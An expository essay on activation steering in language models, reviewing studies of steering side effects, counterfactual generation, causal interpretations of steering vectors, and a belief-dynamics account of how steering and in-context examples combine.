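Until recently, researchers measured the side effects of steering vectors on a few properties at a time. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured them for 67 behaviours at once in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours range from showing empathy and using analogies to making small code changes and refusing risky requests.

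For each behaviour they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained two versions of the same prompt, one written to express the behaviour and the other to suppress it, so the contrast sets were matched at least on the request. They kept a vector only if adding it reliably shifted its intended behaviour, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured the behaviours whose vectors were dropped.

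Ong and colleagues added each vector to the residual stream near the middle of the network, at every token of the prompt and the answer. They first found how strongly they could apply each vector before the text degenerated. They then chose five strengths within that range and sampled four answers at each strength for each of 96 prompts. The prompts covered six kinds of situation: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. This produced about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

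For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to one behaviour's scores against the steering strength for another, then averaged the slopes across prompts. Each average is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix, with the steered behaviour as the row and the measured behaviour as the column. Multiplying the slope by the width of the usable range gives the total change in the score.

Between 33% and 50% of the off-diagonal entries were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Some were much larger, such as the 1.09-point rise in the initiative score when Gemma-3-4B was steered toward clear explanations of policy. The number of side effects also varied widely. In the same model, the vector for initiative changed 36 other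 behaviours and the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects depend on the direction of the vector.

The side effects were strongly correlated. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increase together at one end of this pattern, and brevity and punchiness increase together at the other. Many vectors, whatever their name, made the model elaborate more or less. The scoring model doesn't seem to have produced this pattern, since the strongest pattern in the scores of ordinary, unsteered answers accounted for only 9–10% of their variance. Answer length doesn't fully explain it either, because the pattern remained when Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for length. In 43–50%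 of the significant effects, however, most of the change came from something other than this pattern.

So matched prompts did not produce vectors that change only one thing. The experiment doesn't show how much the matching helped, because it has no unmatched vectors for comparison. The remaining side effects have at least three possible explanations, and the matrix shows only their combined effect. A prompt that calls for initiative may lead the model to prepare a longer answer, in which case the correlation comes from the model's own expectations, as it did with the true and false answers above. Some side effects may follow from the intended change, since an assistant that volunteers next steps will naturally give more examples. Later layers may also turn a change in one variable into changes in several.

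### What asymmetric side effects imply about causes

If a vector for behaviour A changes behaviour B, the vector for B need not change A in the same way. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen). In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter retest that required both effects to be significant confirmed all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could test in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

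Inferring causal direction from such a matrix requires assuming that each vector sets only one variable, which is still in question. Without that assumption, finding that setting A changes B while setting B leaves A unchanged does not show that A causes B.

If one vector contains more of the other's property than the reverse, that difference means little, because correlation alone can produce it. In the expertise example, 90% of experts and 40% of other speakers are truthful, so an unmatched vector for expertise would be e + 0.5t. The vector for truthfulness was t + 0.32e. The coefficients 0.5 and 0.32 differ only because half of the speakers are truthful and a fifth are experts. Both come from the same covariance between the two properties, 0.08, divided by the variance of expertise (0.16) to give 0.5 and by the variance of truthfulness (0.25) to give 0.32.

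Opposite signs are harder to explain this way. Correlations within a single collection of texts must give the two coefficients the same sign, because the divisors are always positive. An overlap between the directions t and e is symmetrical, so it can't explain the opposite signs for thoroughness and uncertainty either. Ong and colleagues wrote a separate set of prompts for each behaviour, so the two properties may have gone together in one set and not in the other. Or the layers after the injection may respond differently to the two vectors. The signs may also depend on how such answers develop, since a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer that focuses on what is uncertain may end early.

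Pairs with effects in both directions are a problem for a simple causal reading even when the signs agree. In a causal diagram without loops, A and B can't cause each other, so if each vector set exactly one variable, at most one of the two effects could exist. The percentages above imply that every model has well over a hundred pairs with both effects. The causal reading could still hold if thoroughness in one sentence of an answer influences the hedging in the next, which influences thoroughness in the one after. A diagram with separate variables for each sentence has no loops and still allows effects in both directions. The matrix contains scores only for whole answers, so it can't distinguish this explanation from one in which vectors change several things at once.

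Researchers often judge the risk of side effects by the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, so it can't predict asymmetric side effects, such as those of opposite sign. In tests on behaviours left out of the fitting, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the direction for refusal showed no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusals. Ong and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that making steering vectors perpendicular to each other does not stop them from interfering.

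Their own forecasts represent the steered behaviour by its vector v and the measured behaviour by a probe r, which predicts the score from activations a few layers later. A linear map W, fitted to ordinary unsteered text, estimates how a change at the steered layer will affect activations at the probe's layer. The predicted side effect is the dot product of Wv and r. For the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

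The gain is real but modest. Cosine similarity predicted the sign nearly as well in the tenth of cases it ranked highest (66–75%), and on directly comparable cases the difference was too small to establish. The forecasts also missed most of the large side effects, and knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a better guide to where they would occur. All the scores depend on the judging model. Its ratings closely matched those of a second model, but reached the agreed level of correlation with a human rater's on only four of the fifteen behaviours the rater checked.

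### The same text with and without steering

Average scores can hide how steering changes a particular text. Running the model with and without steering on the same random numbers shows that change. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) made this practical in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* and extended it to texts whose random numbers nobody recorded.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. One method for generating counterfactual texts adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly and separates the model's contribution from chance. Given an existing text, the method finds random numbers that could have produced it, applies the intervention, and generates the text again with the same numbers. If the intervention doesn't alter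 the scores, the text is identical. A token can change only if the intervention raised the probability of its replacement relative to its own. Other ways of drawing tokens could give the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts, so the result depends partly on the sampling method.

Ravfogel and colleagues gave the models the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and compared the continuations. One intervention steered toward female rather than male subjects. They had fitted it only to biographies of professors, so that the women and men had the same profession. They also tested a published version of Llama 3 that had been steered toward honesty. Few Wikipedia sentences involve either property, so a precise intervention should have left most continuations unchanged.

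Both interventions changed unrelated sentences. When Llama 3 described a species of moth, the unsteered model placed it in Sri Lanka, the model steered for gender placed it in New Guinea, and the model steered for honesty put it in a different family of moths. In a biography that GPT-2-XL generated, steering for gender wrongly changed an assistant professor's field from education to microbiology and immunology, and failed to change the pronoun "he".

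Ravfogel and colleagues point out that small differences accumulate. A tiny shift in the scores can change one token, and everything after it then continues a different text, which may place the moth on another island. Their comparison therefore shows that steering affects unrelated text, but not that the vector contains anything specific to moths. Showing that would require looking at the probabilities before the first token changes, or checking whether the changes go consistently in one direction, as they do in Ong and colleagues' matrix.

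They also edited a single fact in the weights of GPT-2-XL, moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. This was their most precise intervention, yet it still altered unrelated Wikipedia text by 10–15%, measured by edit distance. In one sentence about the Louvre, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding from Paris in 1308 to Rome in 1108. A do-operation on the museum's location would not have changed its founder, since the founding came first. The edited model instead generated a past that fits the new location, as it would for a fact it had observed. Part of the reason may be that the word "Rome" was already in the text by then, where it acts like any other evidence.

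### When steered texts are the treatment in an experiment

Social scientists face the same problem when they use steering to study readers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether civility makes people more likely to agree with a comment at a town meeting. The researcher can steer a language model to write a more civil and a less civil version of the comment, then assign the versions to readers at random. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers comparable, but the versions may still differ in more than civility.

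In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and tends to shift correlated features of the text as well. They steer with single directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of a difference of means, so the concern also applies to directions that don't come from contrast sets. If the steered comments are also longer and better argued, readers may agree with them for those reasons.

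The usual remedy is to control for the other features by comparing texts that differ in civility but are otherwise similar. Researchers represent each text by an embedding, a vector that another network computes from it, and compare texts whose embeddings match. But a good embedding also encodes civility, so texts with the same embedding don't differ in civility and can't be used to measure its effect. A cruder embedding lets matched texts differ in civility but misses some of the features that need controlling.

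Feldman and colleagues resolve this by measuring how strongly each text expresses the target feature, predicting the embedding from that measurement, and subtracting the prediction. The remainder should describe the text apart from the target feature. In simulations with real texts and artificial outcomes, controlling for the remainder gave much better estimates than controlling for the whole embedding.

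This deals well with features that vary from text to text, but it can't do much about a feature that the vector always adds in the same proportion. If a steering vector is t + 0.32e, expertise rises in step with truthfulness in every steered text. The subtraction then removes that part of expertise from the controls along with truthfulness, so the estimated effect of truthfulness includes the effect of the added expertise. More data from the same vector would not fix this. It would take a second vector that mixes the two properties differently, or additional assumptions that rule such cases out.

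### Sadness and anger

A better contrast set can separate two correlated properties only if they have separate directions. The argument so far has assumed that they do, but some properties may not. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate from 0 to 10, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They then steered the model toward one emotion and asked for the ratings again. Steering toward sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings.

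The story stayed the same, so no new event could have justified the extra anger. If the vector set sadness from outside, anger should have risen only if the model represents sadness as a cause of anger. If the vector acted as evidence that the story was sadder than it seemed, a rise would be reasonable, because sad stories often contain things to be angry about. Anger would also rise if the sad passages in the contrast set were angrier than the others, because the vector would then include anger. The ratings fit the last two explanations equally well.

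Bigelow and colleagues offer a more geometric explanation. They mapped the emotions using the model's ratings of many stories, and found that the side effects correlated with distances on the map at 0.65. The map closely resembles one that psychologists derived from human judgments in the 1970s, in which emotions vary mainly in how pleasant and how intense they are. On this view, sadness and anger share a component, unpleasantness. Matching the contrast set for anger would then remove part of what makes a story sad, weakening the sadness vector rather than purifying it.

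In one of their comparisons, difference-of-means vectors affected the other emotions less than vectors taken from probes did, but their largest effect on the target emotion was also smaller. This is consistent with shared components causing side effects. But in the control condition, which used arbitrary concepts chosen to have no common structure, the unintended effects were larger and the intended ones smaller, so shared components can't be the only source of side effects.

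### Which intervention did the vector perform?

Suppose a researcher adds a vector for truthfulness and the model's estimate of expertise rises from 0.2 to 0.36. One could say that the vector set only truthfulness, and that truthfulness causes expertise in the model's picture of the world. One could also say that the vector set both variables, or that it acted as an observation. The activations before and after are the same under all three descriptions.

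Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, examine this problem for causal models in general. A causal model predicts what follows from an intervention such as do(B = 5), but someone has to decide which real-world actions count as which interventions. They use a dialogue to show how this decision can go wrong. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that leaves A unchanged, she declares her prediction confirmed.

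If an action counts as the intended intervention only when it has the predicted effects, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every test. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule meeting four reasonable requirements is circular in this way for every action that has an observable effect, so avoiding the circularity means dropping at least one requirement. The first is that an action that produces exactly the results predicted for some intervention should count as that intervention. The second is that no action should count as two interventions with different predicted results. The third is that whether an action counts should not depend on which other interventions are under consideration. The fourth is that an action that creates dependencies the causal diagram rules out should not count as an intervention.

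Steering research could easily make this mistake. A researcher might try twenty vectors for truthfulness, discard those that also change expertise, and report that the remaining one doesn't. This shows that such a vector exists, which is useful for building a tool. It isn't evidence that steering behaves like a do-operation, because the selection guaranteed that the remaining vector would leave expertise unchanged on that test.

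A second problem arises when the variable is a composite, because there is then more than one way to change it, and the effects can differ. Jørgensen and colleagues use the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind, LDL, and a protective kind, HDL. In their stylised version, one more unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and one more unit of HDL lowers it by 1. People with a total one unit higher have a score 0.5 higher on average, but raising the total by one unit doesn't have that effect in either case. It raises the score by 2 if done through LDL and lowers it by 1 if done through HDL.

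Truthfulness may well be a composite of this kind. A speaker can become more truthful by ceasing to deceive, which would make their answers more informative, or by keeping quiet about things they don't know, which would make them less informative. Researchers could therefore get two "truthfulness vectors" with opposite effects on how much the model says, one from a contrast set pairing lies with honest answers, and the other from a set pairing confident errors with admissions of ignorance. Jørgensen and colleagues make the similar point that several quite different training procedures are meant to make language models more honest, and that people share no intuition that would settle whether these are the same intervention.

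The solution is to decide which interventions will count before looking at their side effects. Jørgensen and colleagues consider several rules, such as counting only the simplest action that brings about the desired change. But which action is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. In one of their examples, a figure can walk to any of three places on the left, two with a reward and one with a penalty. If the simplest action is to pick one of these places at random, the figure gets a reward two times out of three. If it is to take the shortest walk, the figure always gets the penalty. Similarly, in steering, the vector that changes the activations least could differ from the one that changes the model's predictions least, even when both target the same property.

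A rule based on the contrast set seems more promising. A vector could count as setting truthfulness if it comes from pairs of texts that establish the speaker's expertise and differ only in whether the speaker tells the truth. Because this rule depends only on the texts, the steered model can still fail the test. Ong and colleagues used a looser rule, under which a vector counted as steering a behaviour if it reliably moved that behaviour's score in the right direction, whatever it did to the others. This allowed them to discover side effects, but it also meant that they used "steering toward initiative" to describe a change to the activations that altered 36 other behaviours.

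## Steering as a shift in prior belief

Researchers can measure how a steering vector combines with a prompt, although whether the vector counts as setting truthfulness depends partly on rules they choose. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues propose a formula for how the two combine. In their account, prompting and steering both change the model's belief in a hidden concept, such as whether the speaker has a psychopathic personality. "Belief" here means only a probability inferred from the model's answers. Examples in the prompt supply evidence about the concept, while steering changes how probable the concept was before any evidence.

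If steering shifts a model's prior belief, the steered model still uses the prompt as evidence, and enough evidence in the prompt can override the steering. Steering would then be more like adding evidence than like a do-operation.

### Evidence from examples

Let c be the concept, c′ its absence and x the prompt. Bayes' rule is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability of c divided by the probability of c′:

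P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second measures how much better c predicts the prompt than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds L equal the log prior odds plus the evidence. The logistic function converts log odds back into a probability:

P(c | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log odds of 2 to 0.88, and log odds of −2 to 0.12.

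The prompts in question contain N examples, each consisting of a question and the answer that someone with the persona would give. Every such answer counts against c′. If each counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, but language models learn more slowly than that from long lists of examples. Earlier studies found that a model's error on the nth example falls towards its floor roughly as 1/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the evidence from each example shrinks in the same way, from A for the first to A/n^α for the nth. Adding up N examples gives approximately

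A · N^(1−α) / (1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ stands for A/(1−α). With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples. The discount is there to match observed behaviour and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would give the hundredth as much weight as the first.

### The term for steering

The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis, in a fairly strong form. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that an activation h is a sum of concept directions, each with its own coefficient, and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. They also assume that a linear function of the activation gives the log odds of the concept, L = w·h + k, where w is a fixed vector and k a fixed number. Let m be the steering strength, since α is already in use. Adding m·d to the activation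 gives

w·(h + m·d) + k = (w·h + k) + m(w·d)

The product w·d doesn't depend on the prompt. Steering therefore shifts the log odds by the same amount, a·m, whatever the text contains. Putting the three terms together:

L = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds, which are negative if the model starts out sceptical of the concept.

The constant shift requires only the linear readout. The perpendicular directions matter for side effects, because a readout for another concept will also shift unless its product with d is zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it, and the derivation needs both. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) says that a direction represents a concept if moving along it makes the concept more likely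 and leaves causally unrelated attributes unchanged. Even this strict definition allows a truthfulness direction to change expertise, because expertise is a cause of truthfulness.

### How many examples steering replaces

The concept becomes more likely than not when L reaches zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent is 2. N* is 6² = 36 examples without steering, 4² = 16 at strength 1, and 2² = 4 at strength 2. Steering away from the persona at strength −1 raises N* to 8² = 64. The table shows the probability of the persona for several combinations.

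| Examples in the prompt | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Every step to the right adds 2 to the log odds, but the change in probability varies widely. Steering at strength 1 raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples and by 38 points with 16 examples. A researcher who tested the vector only on short prompts could conclude that it has almost no effect.

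The number of extra examples needed to match the effect of steering grows with the number already given. Steering at strength 1 has the same effect as 20 more examples when there are already 16, and 36 more when there are already 64, because each later example adds less evidence.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same crossover formula, without the steering term, for models that learn the structure of a graph from examples. It proposes that b depends on how complex the hypothesis is, so that a model needs more evidence before adopting a more complex one.

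### The persona experiments

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that language models ordinarily avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset contains 1,000 statements, and the model must answer Yes or No to whether it would say each one. The answer that fits the persona is Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so a vector that merely made "Yes" more likely would not raise the average score.

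The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples, all consistent with the persona. For each of 25 prompt lengths, the researchers drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They steered with a difference-of-means vector at a single layer because most layers gave no clear effect. Layer 12 worked best in Llama-3.1-8B.

They then fitted a, b, γ and α to data from 29 steering strengths, holding out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting those from the rest. The held-out predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five datasets, and predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona, but the formula fitted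 it just as well (0.98). The formula fitted less well for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science (0.87).

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because once a model has adopted a persona, its probability stays near 1 for all longer prompts, and almost any S-shaped curve would fit that plateau. Most of the held-out steering strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit. The crossover correlation is better evidence because it depends on where the change occurs. Both correlations describe averages over many prompts, so the formula could still poorly predict how steering affects a single prompt.

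The log odds rose roughly linearly with steering strength between −1 and 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full S-shaped response held between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. At much higher strengths, the probability drifted towards 0.5 even with long prompts, probably because the activations had left the range the model produces naturally.

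Steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that these models might represent the belief non-linearly, that their method might have produced poor vectors, or that the models might not represent the persona. Any of these explanations would reconcile the result with the theory, so the theory doesn't yet predict which models will respond to steering.

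### Does the S-shaped response require a belief?

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same response to steering in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the probabilities of paired answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The log odds rose linearly at low steering strengths, then bent and levelled off. Fine-tuning a few of a model's weights and scaling the change up or down gave much the same curve, so the linear stretch isn't unique to steering vectors.

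Their fitted formula also covers higher steering strengths. It multiplies the sum of the steering term and the prompt's contribution by a damping factor that falls as steering gets stronger. Past the linear range, steering therefore both adds to the evidence in the prompt and reduces how much that evidence counts.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived a similar S-shaped curve from a much simpler model, in which a single linear step turns the steered vector into scores for the next token. If a token is three times as probable after texts with the property as after texts without it, steering at strength 1 with a difference-of-means vector triples the token's weight, and strength 2 multiplies it by nine, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The same factor applies after every prompt. Taimeskhanov et al. also found mostly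 S-shaped curves in eleven real language models.

In the simplified model, a concept is only a group of words, yet steering still adds a constant to log odds. This weakens the case that steering works by changing a belief, since an additive effect is expected wherever a linear step leads directly to the output probabilities. The effect is more surprising after steering at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, because twenty more layers follow. But Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer that fits the persona equals the model's belief in the persona, so their data can't show whether steering changed the answers by changing a belief or changed them more directly.

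### Prior belief, virtual evidence and contrary examples

If the belief reading is correct, changing the prior and adding evidence have the same effect in this formula. In the invented example, steering at strength 1 multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, and the result is the same whether this happens before or after the model counts the examples.

A constant shift in log odds is therefore equivalent to virtual evidence of fixed strength. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives the standard construction, which adds an imaginary variable that depends only on the variable of interest and treats it as observed. For example, a positive result from an unreliable medical test raises the odds of the disease by a fixed factor, and later tests can lower them again.

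A do-operation sets a variable to a value that evidence can't change. In the experiments, however, long prompts brought the persona close to its maximum at every steering strength in the range where the formula held, including negative strengths that pushed against the persona. So the examples in the prompts outweighed the steering. Only an infinite shift in log odds could never be outweighed by evidence, and the models stopped responding normally long before that.

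*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) tests whether steering towards one programming language or library can override a prompt that asks for another. Steering often overrode the prompt when it favoured common choices such as Python or NumPy, but was less reliable for rarer ones such as CuPy. One would expect such mixed results if steering and the prompt each have a finite influence on the same choice, although a single contrary instruction is a limited test.

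### Steering once and steering throughout

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) added new evidence after steering. They showed language models a record of sixteen coin tosses and measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next toss. Their steering vector was the difference between mean activations on records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. Adding this vector once, at the last few positions of the record, shifted Llama-3.1-8B's prediction by about as much as a real difference between such records would. The shift in Qwen3-8B was similar or larger.

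Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the steered difference remained, compared with 42% of the difference between real records. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24% remained, compared with 43%. The steered difference did not fade when a passage about a town library replaced the new tosses, so the new evidence, rather than the added text, must have removed it.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running count of the evidence behind a prediction but re-estimate it from the text each time. On that view, a steered belief is easily lost because no tosses in the text support it. They also tried to add the missing support using the difference between activations on records of 64 and 8 tosses, but this did not make the short record harder to overturn. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the steered difference at least as well as a real one. This may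 be because most of its layers carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of attending to earlier tokens, but results from one model aren't enough to confirm that.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues steered throughout the prompt, so their formula does not cover single additions of the vector. When Li and colleagues kept the vector in place at every position, the result depended on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector shifted the log odds by a constant amount, as the formula predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew as new tosses arrived. In Qwen3-8B, the vector did not affect the prediction until new tosses arrived, and then it cut the response to them from 0.67 to 0.10, where 1 would mean following the new tosses completely.

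Even the constant offset is hard to explain as a changed prior, because a coin's bias can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose one observer has seen 12 heads in 16 tosses and another has seen 4. If both started with no preference among possible biases, their predictions for the next toss differ by 1.9 in log odds. After both see another 16 tosses with 8 heads, the difference falls to about 1.0. If they instead see another 160 tosses with 80 heads, it falls to about 0.2. The effect of any reasonable prior about the coin fades in this way, but the offset in Llama-3.1-8B did not. Steering there looks more like a steady bias on each answer, or like a new piece of virtual evidence at each steered position. The persona formula avoids the problem because it treats the persona as either present or absent, so a change to the prior odds persists as a constant.

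### Two ways to reach a probability of 0.6

Like virtual evidence, a soft intervention leaves room for later evidence. It changes the probabilities of a variable from outside without fixing its value. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) compares a soft intervention to silencing a gene, which reduces the gene's activity, and a hard intervention, such as a do-operation, to knocking the gene out. Neither kind of intervention changes the variable's causes, but after a soft intervention the variable still depends on them.

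The expertise example shows the difference. Of its 1,000 speakers, 180 are truthful experts, 320 are truthful non-experts, 20 are untruthful experts and 480 are untruthful non-experts. Suppose steering raises the probability of truthfulness from 0.5 to 0.6.

If steering acts as virtual evidence, it multiplies the odds of truthfulness by 1.5. The truthful speakers then count as 270 experts and 480 non-experts, while the untruthful speakers still count as 20 experts and 480 non-experts. Of the total of 1,250, 750 are truthful and 290 are experts. The probability of expertise rises from 0.2 to 0.232, exactly as it did when the speaker claimed to be truthful.

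If steering acts as a soft intervention, it could, for instance, make every speaker 10 percentage points more likely to be truthful. All 200 experts and half of the 800 others are then truthful, which again makes 600 in 1,000. The intervention doesn't change who is an expert, so the probability of expertise stays at 0.2.

| Truthfulness after steering | Expertise if steering is virtual evidence | Expertise if steering is a soft intervention |
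|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no steering) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.232 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.2 |

The belief dynamics formula covers only one concept and its absence, so it cannot represent the second and third columns. It could fit the truthfulness figures perfectly and still leave the question open. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues later studied several related concepts at once, but found it hard to model the gradual build-up of evidence directly because ordinary text varies so much in how much evidence it contains.

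### What a second variable could show

To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure a cause of the steered variable, and could use the crossover formula to design the measurement. In the invented persona example, the persona has a probability of 0.5 at three points: 36 examples with no steering, 16 examples at strength 1, and 4 examples at strength 2. Suppose something in the speaker's past makes the persona more likely, and the examples reveal nothing about this past except through the persona. The researcher could ask the model about the speaker's past at each of the three points.

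If steering is virtual evidence, the estimate should be the same at all three, because it depends only on how probable the persona is. If it is a soft intervention, the estimate should fall back towards its starting value as steering replaces the examples, because only the examples are evidence about the past.

The estimate of a cause could also rise because the steering vector has a component for the cause as well as the target. Stronger steering would help to separate these explanations. In the expertise example, 36% of truthful speakers are experts, so virtual evidence about truthfulness cannot raise the estimate of expertise above 0.36. A vector with its own expertise component could raise it further, so an estimate of 0.5 would indicate such a component.

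The effect may be hard to detect at low strengths. In the study of 67 behaviours by Ong and colleagues, the smallest detectable side effect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 4. If that scale mapped linearly onto probabilities from 0 to 1, the rise in expertise from 0.2 to 0.232 would be just under 0.10 points. Steering truthfulness to 0.9 would raise expertise by nearly 0.4 points, which would be easy to detect with the same design, but it may be difficult to steer that strongly while staying within the range where steering works as intended.

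### How clamping differs from adding a vector

If the component along a direction encodes the log odds of truthfulness, clamping that component sets the log odds to the same value after every prompt. A plot of the probability against the number of examples would then be a flat line, whereas adding a vector only shifts the S-shaped curve sideways.

The clamped value can represent a probability short of certainty, such as 0.6. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) contrasts virtual evidence with Jeffrey's rule, which starts from the new probability instead of from a factor. Jeffrey's rule weights the probability of expertise for a truthful speaker by 0.6 and for an untruthful speaker by 0.4. This gives 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.232, the same as virtual evidence. The two rules give different results once the prompt also contains evidence.

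Suppose the speaker has already said something false, which lowers the probability that they are truthful to 0.1 and the probability that they are an expert to 0.072. The researcher steers only after this. The table compares two interpretations of clamping with adding a vector, which is interpreted as virtual evidence with a factor of 1.5.

| Reading of the steering | Truthfulness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
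| Adding a vector, as virtual evidence | 0.14 | 0.086 |
| Clamping, as Jeffrey's rule | 0.6 | 0.232 |
| Clamping, as an intervention from that point on | 0.6 | 0.072 |

We can use the truthfulness column to tell adding from clamping, and the expertise column to tell the two interpretations of clamping apart. Those interpretations differ by 0.16 when the conversation begins with a lie, five times the difference after a neutral prompt, so starting with a lie would make the test more sensitive.

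In practice a clamped curve might not be perfectly flat, because later layers can restore what the clamp removed. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues only added vectors, so their experiments don't show how flat a clamped curve would be.

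## Setting the time period

Suppose a researcher steers a language model from 2025 to 1985. If the model uses one hidden year for all its predictions, this single change should make it name Ronald Reagan as president, write about 1995 in the future tense, stop using words such as "smartphone", and answer 1985 when asked the current year.

The year has hardly any causes in the simulated world, so setting it by steering can't show whether the intervention acts as a do-operation or as a conclusive observation. But it can still test whether the model has a single latent variable for the year.

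If the predictor represents the year as a latent variable, every prediction relies on the same probabilities for the possible years, whether the next word is a verb, a name or a date. However steering changes those probabilities, the tense, facts, vocabulary and stated date must all be consistent with a single set of them.

### Dates in prompts

Putting a future date in the prompt may not be enough to make a model predict text from that date. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered asking for research posts from 2050, but their best guess was that the models of the time would produce present-day text that only claimed to come from the future. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when they told it to write from a later date. They also asked an earlier version of the model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that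 it had accepted with earlier dates.

The pattern was erratic, since the same article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100. The model also accepted an article about success in the midterm elections dated to a year without midterms. Hubinger and colleagues were therefore only weakly confident that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They also dropped an example where a future date had seemed to improve an answer, because after further tests they were unsure the effect was real.

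Those models are long out of date, but the difficulty they illustrate is general. A date in a prompt is an observation, and if a predictor has been trained on no real documents from 2050, another explanation for that date, such as forgery, may well be more probable. One remedy Hubinger and colleagues suggested was to train on text in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text later than any it has seen. Steering might avoid the difficulty altogether, because it changes the model's activations directly instead of supplying a document that could be a forgery. But it needs an internal representation of the year to act on.

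### The year in verb tenses and the year the model states

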